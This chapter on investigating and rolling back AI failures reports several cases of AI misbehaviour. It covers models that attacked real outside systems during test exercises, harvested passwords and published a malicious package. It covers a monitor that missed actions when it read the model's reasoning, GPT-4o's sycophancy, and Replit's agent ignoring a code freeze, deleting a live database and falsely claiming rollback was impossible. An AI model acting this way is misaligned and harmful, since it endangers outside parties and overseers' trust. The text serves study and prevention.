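| Failed safeguard | A check that should have stopped the failure | Code reviews, automated tests and use by staff, none of which caught the bug |

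The trigger meets only the first half of the definition. If the user had come back after 50 minutes instead of 70, that session would have gone well, but the next user to take a long break would have had the same problem. A failed safeguard can meet both halves, because a test that caught the bug would have kept it from every user. Listing the safeguard separately is still useful, because improving the test and correcting the code are different repairs.

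With subtle failures, the question is often what the rate of bad answers would have been without the fault. If a faulty server raises the overall rate from 5% to 6%, it accounts for one in six bad answers, or (6 − 5)/6. Among only the requests sent to that server, the rate might be 50% instead of 5%, in which case the fault accounts for nine in ten.

The simple test of removing a suspected cause and checking whether the failure stops can also miss real causes. Suppose a coding session goes wrong if the model either reasons too briefly or loses its earlier reasoning. When both happen, fixing only one doesn't prevent the failure, so an engineer who tried each fix separately would wrongly rule out both causes.

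### The case against a single cause

Some safety researchers think searching for a root cause does more harm than good. Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents, argued that complex systems have many defences, so an accident needs several faults at once and no single one explains it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures to control a whole system, including its management. She objects that when an investigator follows a chain of events backwards, the stopping point is largely arbitrary.

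An incident that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 fits their description well. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 was doing a hacking exercise when it accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it an address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the exercise impossible. The model tried to abort, but the command failed because the harness was misconfigured, and the model tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also had internet access that it was not supposed to have. It broke into an outside party's machine, apparently taking it for part of the exercise, and harvested passwords there.

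The break-in would not have happened without the internet access. It probably also would not have happened if the abort command had worked, or if the model had checked whose machine it was attacking. Naming only one of these problems as the root cause would leave the others unfixed. For example, a working abort command would not have prevented the three similar incidents that Anthropic had disclosed in July, because the models in those incidents were not trying to quit.

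Anthropic's explanation changed in a way that supports the critics. In July it described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, with a misconfigured test environment as the obvious cause. By September it still called the configuration error the proximate cause, but it added that its models had behaved badly once they got out of the test environment and that its pre-release audits had missed this tendency. If the investigation had stopped at the network settings, it would have found a real cause, but the fix would not have addressed the models' behavior or the gap in the audits.

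The term "root cause" is still useful as a claim about a remedy, and one report may contain several such claims. Engineers can check a claim like "If we isolate the test environment, models in it can't attack outsiders", but a finding that the system was complex gives them nothing to remove. The critics are right that choosing which necessary condition to repair is a judgment, often influenced by cost, so a report should name the conditions that the company decided not to repair.

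### Narrowing down the changes

Operators usually start by matching the onset of a failure to the change log, the dated list of everything they altered. This identifies possible causes but doesn't prove that any of them is responsible. An operator that makes 20 changes a day and can date the onset only to within five days has about 100 changes to consider. Subtle failures are hard to date because the first complaints look like ordinary variation in feedback, as Anthropic found in 2025. Gradual releases make the onset even harder to date. A change that matches the date may also have only exposed an existing fault, as when an Anthropic release that year removed a workaround for a compiler fault.

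To find the faulty change by bisection, an engineer puts the changes in order, rebuilds the system as it was halfway through the list and tests it. If that version is bad, the fault is in the first half of the list; otherwise it is in the second. Each test halves the list, so 100 changes take at most seven tests. Tests of answer quality are noisy, however, and one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half. If each result has a 5% chance of being wrong, all seven will be right only about 70% of the time (0.95⁷).

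Bisection also assumes that there is only one fault to find. Claude Code's default reasoning setting changed on March 4, 2026, and the reasoning bug arrived on March 26. If an engineer had bisected between the good version of March 1 and the bad version of April 5, the midpoint, around March 18, would already have been bad. The search would then have narrowed to the March 4 change without reaching the later bug.

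In a third method, ablation, engineers remove one component at a time from the current system and measure what happens. Unlike a matching date, an improvement after a removal is direct evidence of a cause, if the engineers changed nothing else. But the result applies only when all the remaining components are present. For example, two prompt instructions might cause a failure only in combination, in which case removing either one fixes the problem and each looks solely responsible. Testing ten suspected components individually takes ten removals, but there are 45 pairs and 1,024 possible combinations, so engineers rarely test them all.

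### The Claude Code report of April 2026

Anthropic began to investigate complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026 and published its findings on April 23. The company immediately confirmed that its API and the servers running the models were unaffected, which left the software between the model and the user. It eventually traced the complaints to three separate changes in that software.

| Change | In effect | Users exposed | Symptoms |
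|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Those on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 who kept the default | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that kept clearing old reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Those on the same models who resumed a session after more than an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Instruction to keep text short | April 16 to April 20 | Those on Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 | Lower coding quality |

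The first change deliberately lowered the default effort from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen, and Anthropic's tests had found that medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less intelligent. The company announced the change inside the product. When users complained, it added startup notices and a selector to make the setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium, so it restored the high default. The evidence that this change contributed to the decline is the timing, the earlier tests and what users said. Anthropic has not published an experiment that measures how much of the decline it explains.

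The bug was much harder to isolate because Anthropic's engineers couldn't reproduce it. An internal experiment with message queuing, which customers did not have, interfered with their attempts. The change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning also interfered, because it suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even in the version that customers used. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

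Another clue came from separate complaints that usage limits were running out unexpectedly fast. Claude Code normally saves money by reusing text the servers recently processed, which works only if the beginning of the new request matches the old one. Deleting reasoning on every turn broke the match, and Anthropic believes this explains the complaints about limits. Comparing reuse rates in resumed and uninterrupted sessions might have led engineers to the harness sooner, without anyone having to judge the quality of an answer.

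Anthropic later ran its automatic review tool on the faulty code changes. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, chosen because engineers already knew about it, and Anthropic did not report how many false alarms the tool raises on sound code.

The third cause, an instruction to write briefly, had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found it during the investigation by ablation, removing lines from the system prompt one by one and running a broader set of evaluations. One of these evaluations showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic says the instruction hurt performance in combination with other changes to the prompt, so it might have been harmless in a different prompt.

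The 3% figure is somewhat uncertain because Anthropic did not give its margin of error or say how many comparisons it made. If engineers tested 20 lines on ten evaluations, and each of the 200 comparisons had a 5% chance of showing a false drop, they would expect ten false drops. Requiring the same drop on two models would reduce that to 0.5 (200 × 0.05²) if the errors were independent. The agreement between the models therefore makes the result considerably more convincing, though repeating the test with new questions would be better. Removing the line was easy, so Anthropic didn't need to be certain.

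Only the first two of the three changes overlapped, for 12 days. Between April 10 and April 16, none of the three was in effect for users who had installed the corrected version. If the changes fully explain the decline, complaints should have fallen that week and risen again afterwards. Anthropic has not published the complaint counts needed to check this.

Users had reason to object to the delay. InfoQ counted six weeks of complaints, and Willison (2026) wrote after the report that two months of complaints had turned out to be "grounded in real problems". Anthropic took 34 days to reverse the first change and 15 to fix the bug. It can reasonably defend the 15 days because the bug was well hidden, but the 34 days are harder to excuse because the company knew the date of the change and had itself measured a small loss of intelligence. Anthropic credited users' specific, reproducible examples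 with making the repairs possible, and it reset all subscribers' usage limits on the day of the report.

Several of the company's promised changes would make the next investigation easier. The company will have more staff use the exact version customers have, run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt, and gradually roll out changes that might reduce intelligence.

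### Replays and transcripts

When an agent does something harmful once, investigators may have no change to suspect and no failure rate to compare. They can instead replay the run from a chosen point, alter one thing the model sees, and count how often it repeats the behavior. Anthropic did this with its 2026 incidents, including the one in which Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target.

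| What the investigators added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| A banner on the company's system saying that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Evidence that the attack was unauthorised made a large difference, but more evidence that the company was real made almost none. The model had already identified its target as real and treated it as part of the exercise. A fix that only helped models recognise real systems would not have addressed the cause.

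Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package, responded differently. Stronger evidence of a real network, introduced just before the model committed to that plan, raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it still went on acting outside its test environment in about 45% of replays, with or without that evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and in 22% of the replays with that statement, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

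Replays can also show that a single outcome was lucky. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, but when investigators reran it from that point, it stopped only about 5% of the time. Someone who read only the original transcript might have concluded that the model would stop reliably.

The method has weaknesses. In longer replays, another model made up the tools' responses. Some replays also began after the model had taken harmful steps, which may have made it more likely to continue. Anthropic tested part of this by inserting a reminder of which systems were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was at the end of the context, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

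Such an investigation still starts with the transcript, which gives the order of events and the model's stated reasons. Those reasons are evidence, but they may be wrong. In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it regretted relying so heavily on what the models wrote. When it showed other copies of Mythos 5 each tool response from the run separately, they judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified such signs in its reasoning about 1% of the time.

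Questioning the model afterwards isn't a reliable way to find the cause, because its answers can depend on how the question is framed. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when investigators described the question as private, and in 13% otherwise. An AI that reads transcripts for an investigator can also adopt the point of view of the model under investigation. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't. METR's chief scientist had the same trouble with AI analysis of OpenAI's agents, and called it "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

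An alarming action does not by itself prove a bad motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues for a discipline of "model forensics" partly because closer study of worrying behaviour has mostly turned up benign explanations. Anthropic's investigation, by contrast, moved from a fairly benign explanation to a worse one. Both are reasons to wait until after the first report to describe a model's motives.

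### When the cause lies in training

An engineer can test whether a line in a system prompt caused a failure by deleting it and rerunning the evaluations. Engineers can't remove the effect of one training task from a finished model in the same way, because every task adjusts many of the same weights. They would have to train a second model without the suspected material, which may be extremely expensive. There are also more possible causes to check than for a product change, unless the behaviour appears right after a known change, as when GPT-4o began to flatter people soon after OpenAI altered its rewards.

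Investigators can begin by searching the training records. Anthropic wanted to know why Mythos 5 so readily explained away evidence that got in the way of its task, a habit the company calls biased reasoning. It used AI classifiers to look for milder versions in the records of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards. The classifiers flagged 3.4% of episodes early in that stage, 1.7% in the middle and 2.0% late. The rate should have risen if the rewards had been teaching the habit directly.

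The classifiers also found a closer match. In about 0.025% of episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that its surroundings were simulated. Most of these episodes involved mock websites where a flaw made the intended solution unavailable. The model was right that these websites were simulated. Anthropic raised the possibility that it had learned to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure, but could not confirm this. A search like this finds similar episodes, but counting them doesn't measure how strongly they affected the model.

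A search also can't find training tasks that were left out. Anthropic had prepared some tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. Anthropic released the version trained without them, which employees found much more usable. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs.

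Anthropic later resumed training from a copy of the model saved midway through, using a larger set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the saved copy averaged 5.2, the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the new version averaged 2.8. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving the tasks out was a mistake.

This is better evidence than a search, because the company changed the training and measured the result. It still doesn't establish that the omission caused the attack, because the new version had more of these tasks than Anthropic had originally removed, and the released version had also been penalized for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic concluded that it could not identify a single root cause.

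*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied how much of the text that a model first learns from described AI systems behaving badly or well, then tested which actions the models chose. Adding text about misbehaving AI raised the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%, and adding text about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. These experiments can show that a category of text affects a model's choices, but an investigator would need further evidence to connect that text with a particular incident.

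METR set out what an outside inquiry should cover in *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, published on July 28, 2026. A propensity is what a model tends to try to do, as opposed to what it is able to do. According to The Decoder, METR's first group of questions concerns the behaviour itself:

- which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards running
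- how the agent's reasoning developed during the incident
- whether the agent deceived people, or several copies of a model colluded
- whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances

The second group of questions is about causes. Investigators should find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the underlying causes. The last question corresponds to the second half of the definition of a root cause, and companies can easily neglect it once they have announced a fix.

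METR asks for access that would let its investigators run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts or use the original environments, interview staff, and run classifiers over the training data. For the most thorough inquiries, it also suggests ablation tests, in which the developer retrains a model with parts of the data removed.

The retraining tests would give the strongest evidence, but the number of runs grows quickly. With 20 categories of training data, removing one at a time takes 20 runs. Because two runs on identical data can differ, an investigator might do each run three times, plus three runs with nothing removed, for a total of 63. Testing every pair of categories would take another 190 runs, even without repeats. Restarting from a saved copy of the model, as Anthropic did, takes much less compute but can only test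 the effects of training after that point. Using small models also takes less compute, but the behaviour under investigation may appear only in very capable models.

Outsiders have this access only if a company grants it. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period in question and to employees who may share confidential information. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that companies under examination still have considerable control over what outsiders see and what becomes public. Investigators without the training records can establish what an agent did and perhaps what would have stopped it, but they can only guess why the model had that tendency.

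### Finding the faulty step automatically

Mythos 5's transcript contains 1,881 actions. Reading such a record closely takes a long time, so researchers have tried to get language models to find the step where a run went wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines this as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. For the deleted archive folder, that would be the step that left the user's instruction out of the summary, not the deletion itself.

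*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) compared three ways for a model to find the mistake that made a multi-agent run fail. In the all-at-once procedure, the model reads the whole log and names the responsible agent and step. In the step-by-step procedure, it reads the log in order and decides after each step whether a mistake has just occurred. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then divides that half again.

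If a model checks a log one step at a time and wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, it has only a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) of reaching a mistake at step 17 without a false alarm. Binary search needs just six decisions for a log of 64 steps, but if each is right 90% of the time, all six will be right in only 53% of cases. Reading the whole log at once avoids these accumulating errors, but the model then has to find one detail in a very long text.

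Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) reports that 126 come from automatically designed teams of agents and 58 from a hand-built system called Magentic-One, and that human experts discussed the labels over several rounds until they agreed. *DeFA* (2026) reran the step-by-step procedure on these runs with three models.

| What the procedure had to find | Success rate across the three models |
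|---|---|
| The responsible agent | 41% to 47% |
| The exact step | 22% to 27% |
| A step no more than one away | 41% to 42% |
| A step no more than three away | 59% to 61% |

Finding the agent that made the mistake is easier than finding the exact step, because an agent usually acts many times and picking any of its steps identifies it. Scores that also count nearby steps as correct depend on the length of the run. A random guess falls within three steps of a randomly placed mistake 58% of the time in a run of ten steps, but only 7% of the time in a run of 100. A score of 60% on a mixture of short and long runs therefore doesn't mean that the tool would help an engineer get close to the mistake in a long run. These results also come from an early, simple procedure that newer methods use as a baseline.

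The human labels are a problem too, because the experts had to judge in hindsight which error was decisive. Who&When Pro, a much larger collection, avoids this. According to *ReCast* (2026), it was built by inserting a single error into each successful run and keeping only the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with known causes, because the same runs had succeeded without the error. But an inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. *BLADE* (2026) removes data left over from the benchmark's construction that would reveal where the error is. It also withholds the correct answer to the task, which an engineer investigating a real failure often won't have.

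Some researchers question whether a failure can be traced to a single step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows that several steps may have induced a failure and that there may be more than one perspective on them, much as Cook and Leveson would recommend. It also asks the model being tested to explain each failure and propose what the agent should have done. Another AI model then scores the explanations from 1 to 10, partly on how well they agree with human judgments. Two other AI judges ranked the tested models in much the same order, though AI judges may share blind spots.

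A tool as accurate as the step-by-step procedure could help an engineer decide where to start reading, but could not settle the cause. A bigger limitation is that these tools choose among the steps of a run, and the cause may be somewhere else. The Claude Code bug was in the harness, so no step in the transcript contained the faulty code. In the affected sessions, a tool would have found many steps where the model forgot or repeated something, and would probably have identified the model as the cause.

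## Containment and rollback

Anthropic's engineers took more than a week to find the bug that deleted Claude Code's earlier reasoning, and the bug kept affecting users during that time. Operators often have to act before an investigation is over, and they can take four kinds of action.

| Action | What the operator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Stops a failure from spreading or continuing before its cause is known | OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt in April 2025 to reduce flattery |
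| Rollback | Returns a changed component to an earlier version | OpenAI put the previous GPT-4o back the next day |
| Forward fix | Releases a new version without the fault | Anthropic wrote new routing logic in September 2025 |
| Withdrawal | Stops offering the product or feature | Meta took down its language model Galactica after three days |

The actions differ in how much the operator has to know. An operator can contain a failure knowing only its symptom, and can roll back knowing only which change is suspect. OpenAI, for example, decided to restore the old GPT-4o before its teams had worked out what went wrong in training. A forward fix requires knowing the cause, or having a good guess at it. Withdrawal requires no diagnosis, but users lose the whole product.

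### Containment measures and their costs

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out an early framework for limiting a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. It sorts the measures into limits on who may use the model, how often, with which features and for what purposes, with shutdown as the last resort. The table lists some of these measures and others that operators have used since, ordered roughly from narrow to broad.

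| Measure | Suits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one tool, such as web browsing | An agent that misuses that tool | Tasks that need the tool fail |
| Block an account | Misuse by a known person | A mistake locks out an innocent customer |
| Add an instruction to the system prompt | An unwanted tone or habit | Answers may get worse in other ways, and the model may not comply |
| Filter outputs | Harmful text that software can recognise | The filter also blocks some harmless answers |
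| Cap requests per hour | Harm that grows with volume | Heavy but legitimate users have to wait |
| Require approval for each action | An agent with broad permissions | People spend time approving, and may stop reading what they approve |
| Admit only customers on an approved list | Misuse by people the operator can't identify | Everyone else loses the service |
| Stop all runs or shut the model down | Severe harm with an unknown cause | Customers' applications break and work in progress is lost |

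Much of the harm from a shutdown falls on customers. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay for toxic output after 16 hours, so few businesses can have depended on it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate to shut down models that hospitals or power companies have built into their systems. They advise developers and customers to agree on a fallback in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Contracts should allow the developer to restrict access, and guarantees of minimum uptime should have exceptions, so that a company does not switch a dangerous model back on to avoid a penalty.

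Someone needs the authority to act at night. In one invented scenario, the head of the security team shuts a model down at about 5 a.m. while the chief executive is asleep, because the response plan allows it. Toyota's Andon cord similarly lets any production-line worker stop the line.

Software can act faster than people, but its triggers need to be set carefully. In the same scenario, an automatic limit closes the service to most users when they mark more than 3% of responses as unsatisfactory. About 15% of responses are faulty in the first hour and 30% in the next, but people see only a tenth of them because other programs consume the rest. If the limit counts all responses, then even if people marked every faulty response they saw, complaints would reach only about 1.5% in the first hour and 3% in the second, which is barely enough to trigger the limit.

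A lower threshold would produce more false alarms. A trigger that runs every hour and is wrong 0.1% of the time will fire by mistake about nine times a year. That is tolerable if the trigger switches on a stricter filter, but not if it shuts down the service. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest low thresholds for mild responses and high ones for drastic responses.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, placed these measures within a wider set of defences and stressed that they depend on agreed thresholds and continuous logging. The original framework by O'Brien and colleagues dealt with catastrophic risks from models that the public could reach, but developers have since had to contain other kinds of failure. OpenAI has used quick prompt edits to contain much milder problems, and in July 2026 Anthropic had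 to stop its own cybersecurity evaluations and OpenAI had to contain agents in a test (a later section describes that incident).

### What an operator can roll back

An operator can return any of the main parts of an AI system to an earlier version, but each has its own difficulties.

| Component | What the operator needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A stored copy, with chips and software that can run it | The switch takes hours, and older faults come back |
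| System prompt | The earlier text | The text may not suit newer weights |
| Harness | The earlier program | Copies on users' computers change only when they update |
| Serving code | The earlier build and its settings | Later security fixes disappear too |
| Routing | The earlier rules and enough servers to follow them | Conversations in progress may stay on the wrong servers |

Storing the old weights takes few resources, but running them for every user requires server capacity. If an operator can take 5% of its servers out of service at a time, and each group needs an hour to load the old weights and pass its checks, the switch takes 20 hours. An operator can replace a system prompt much faster, so a prompt edit is a useful stopgap while the servers switch to the old weights.

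The old parts must also work together. Three recent versions each of the weights, prompt and harness make 27 possible combinations, and the operator may have tested only three or four. The safest rollback is to a complete combination that has already run in public, although this also discards changes that were working well.

After a rollback, user data may not fit the old version. Suppose an update renames a database column from "email" to "contact". If the operator restores the old code but leaves the database alone, the code will look for a column that no longer exists. Restoring the database as well would solve this but erase everything customers had entered since the update. A chatbot's saved memories raise a similar problem, because the old model will read notes that the faulty one helped to write.

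Customers who use a model through an API may get a rollback automatically. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI's "chatgpt-4o-latest" model name pointed to the newest ChatGPT model, so a developer who used it would have received the new behaviour when the model changed. Developers who choose a fixed version avoid these automatic changes, but if that version is faulty, they have to switch to another one themselves.

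An operator can find most of these problems by rolling back a small share of traffic on an ordinary day, timing the change, and checking that old conversations still open. An operator that has never rehearsed a rollback will discover the missing file or the incompatible database during an incident.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By the spring of 2025, OpenAI had already given GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, several major updates. For the April update, engineers built many candidates with slightly different training recipes and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. In trials, users preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructs OpenAI's decision about the update, drawing on New York Times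 interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

OpenAI believes that the new reward for thumbs-up ratings and the other changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described the mistake as too much attention to short-term feedback. A user who enjoys a compliment may click thumbs-up at once and regret the advice a month later, but the rating won't reflect that regret.

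The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and thought it felt off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told The New York Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's published principles for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no pre-release test for it that could have settled whether HH was sycophantic. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

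| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI begins to release the update |
| Friday, April 25 | The update reaches all users |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI decides to reverse it and edits the system prompt late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | The rollback begins and takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Chief executive Sam Altman says that free users have the old version and paid users will follow |
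| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes a detailed account and says that all GPT-4o traffic uses the earlier version |

The release note, which BGR reproduced, announced improvements to memory and technical problem-solving, and "subtle changes" to make the model's responses more proactive. Users noticed at once. When one jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI meant the prompt edit to reduce much of the harm quickly, and carried out the full rollback more slowly to keep the service stable. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) recorded the order in which free and paid users got the old version back.

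OpenAI later admitted that its evaluations had been too narrow, that its user trials had measured the wrong things, and that it should have announced the update properly. It promised to:

- treat faults of behaviour, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the other measurements look good
- add sycophancy tests to its release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
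- sometimes let volunteers try an update first
- explain the known limitations of even small updates

Willison had called the first statement thin, but he was much happier with the second and compared it to a good outage postmortem. The promises address the right weakness, but they depend on managers being willing to hold back a product that users like. The pressure that had favoured HH was still there in October 2025, when the head of ChatGPT told staff that competition was fiercer than ever and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

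### The rollback log

A rollback changes a live system, so it needs its own log. Public accounts of the GPT-4o case contain much of the information such a log would need.

| Field | GPT-4o entry |
|---|---|
| What changed | The model's weights, and earlier a temporary edit to the system prompt |
| From version | The update of April 25, called HH |
| To version | GG, from late March 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
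| Who decided | OpenAI, by Sunday, April 27; the public accounts name nobody |
| On what evidence | User feedback, early usage and other internal signals |
| When it reached which users | Free users by April 29, everyone by May 2 |
| How the operator checked recovery | OpenAI's two statements give no test results |
| What remained | GG was also sycophantic |

Sources disagree about which version OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, identifies it as a version from November 2024, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG. Their account is more convincing, because their sources included employees and because Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. A researcher measuring the effect of the rollback would still need to know for certain, since the comparison would come out differently with each version.

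The log should also include an end date for the temporary prompt edit. If the edit stays in place, it will affect the restored model too, and nobody will know whether a later improvement came from the restored weights or the edit.

Checking recovery requires testing the restored version's behaviour as well as confirming that the old files are running. Suppose an operator gives each version 500 bad business ideas. The faulty version praises 60% of them and the restored version praises 35%, but the operator's goal is 10%. The rollback has restored the earlier behaviour, which is still 25 percentage points above the goal. If the operator logs only "resolved", readers of the log won't know about that gap.

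### When the old version has faults too

OpenAI knew that GG, the version it restored, flattered people, but GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions, and the company did not want to lose those gains. The rollback therefore returned hundreds of millions of people to a model with a milder form of the same fault. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a less validating default model. Critics of rollback can fairly say that restoring an older model may give a false sense of safety.

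GG was still a better choice than HH, and returning to it took about a day, while a newly trained model would have needed weeks of testing or another risky release. The objection is a reason to test the old version for the fault before closing the incident, and to compare a rollback with a forward fix, taking the old version's faults into account.

Suppose an update to a customer service assistant makes it give wrong refund advice in 1,000 conversations a day, at an average cost of $20 each. The faulty version then costs $20,000 a day. A thoroughly tested replacement will be ready in ten days, and the company must choose what to do until then.

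A rollback takes one day. The old version costs $7,000 a day compared with the replacement, $3,000 for its own mistakes and $4,000 for the useful features it lacks. There is a 5% chance that the update did not cause the fault, in which case the company will have both the fault and the old version's shortcomings, at $27,000 a day. The expected cost is

$20,000 + 9 × (0.95 × $7,000 + 0.05 × $27,000) = $92,000

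A forward fix takes two days to write. If it works, there are no further costs. If it fails, the fault lasts for the remaining eight days. With a 50% chance of success, the expected cost is

2 × $20,000 + 0.5 × 8 × $20,000 = $120,000

The company should roll back unless the engineers have at least a 67.5% chance of getting the fix right. Two changes to the example show how much this threshold depends on the circumstances.

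| Situation | Rollback | Forward fix with a 50% chance | Chance at which the two cost the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $92,000 | $120,000 | 67.5% |
| A prompt edit halves the harm at no other cost | $77,500 | $60,000 | 28% |
| The faulty version also has a 1% chance each day of causing a $5 million loss | $164,500 | $420,000 | 96% |

Good containment makes a forward fix more attractive because it limits losses while the team prepares the fix. A small chance of severe harm makes a forward fix less attractive, and the company should then also consider shutting the assistant down. If human staff could take over for less than $70,000, a shutdown would be cheaper than letting the assistant run for even one more day. The least reliable number in the calculation is usually the chance that the fix will work, since the people who estimate it are tired, rushed and attached to their own idea.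 If they aren't sure, they can roll back first and test the fix without customers waiting for it.

### What a rollback cannot undo

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. He had declared a code freeze, which prohibited any changes. After its database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted the live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

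According to SaaStr, Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make changes. But the app used a single database for development and live data, which Lemkin had not realised, so the agent still had permission to change the live data.

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He wrote in posts reproduced by LatestLY that he tried a rollback anyway and it worked. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation from the time, which stated that a rollback included database changes. SaaStr calls the agent's answer a lie, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. A model without the relevant facts can easily invent an answer, so the agent could have given a false one without intending to deceive. Lemkin told Fortune that he would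 challenge such a claim next time.

The case shows that restoring a model and undoing its effects are separate tasks. If Replit had swapped the agent's model for last month's version, the records would still have been missing. Restoring the database brought them back, but the same agent still had the permissions it needed to delete them again. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the deletion should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system, gave the agent access to the documentation and promised a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a true code freeze. Separating the databases is the most valuable change because it works even when the model doesn't follow its instructions.

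Replit has also changed how it restores data. Its *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explains that a rollback now leaves the database unchanged by default. Users can include the development database, but they must restore live data separately, to a chosen moment. Rolling back only the code keeps new entries, but restoring the database erases them. If an agent deletes customer records at noon and the owner notices at three, restoring the database to 11:59 brings the records back but erases every order placed since then. The owner has to save the new orders first and add them again afterwards.

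Restoring data also has a time limit. Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, typically keeps their history for up to seven days. That was ample for Lemkin, who knew about the deletion almost at once. If an agent had instead entered wrong phone numbers in 1% of records for six weeks, every version in the seven-day history would have contained errors. On a personal computer there may be no history at all. Vanlightly describes how, in the same month, Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, deleted the files of a user who was trying it out. Recovering such files depends on what someone had copied beforehand.

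Other actions have effects outside the operator's systems. A company can refund a payment or send a correction after a mistaken email, but the recipient has still read the email. Removing the malicious package that Mythos 5 published in 2026 had no effect on the 15 systems that had already run it. O'Brien and colleagues likewise argue that blocking a user who obtained dangerous information contains little if the information has already spread, although tighter access can still prevent further cases.

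Advice is equally hard to take back. If someone left a job in April 2025 because ChatGPT praised the idea, OpenAI's return to the earlier version, GG, did not restore the job. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. It did not match these cases to particular versions, so nobody can tell from them how many crises an earlier or more thorough rollback might have prevented. An operator that logs the model version with each conversation can at least identify who received the faulty advice and warn them.

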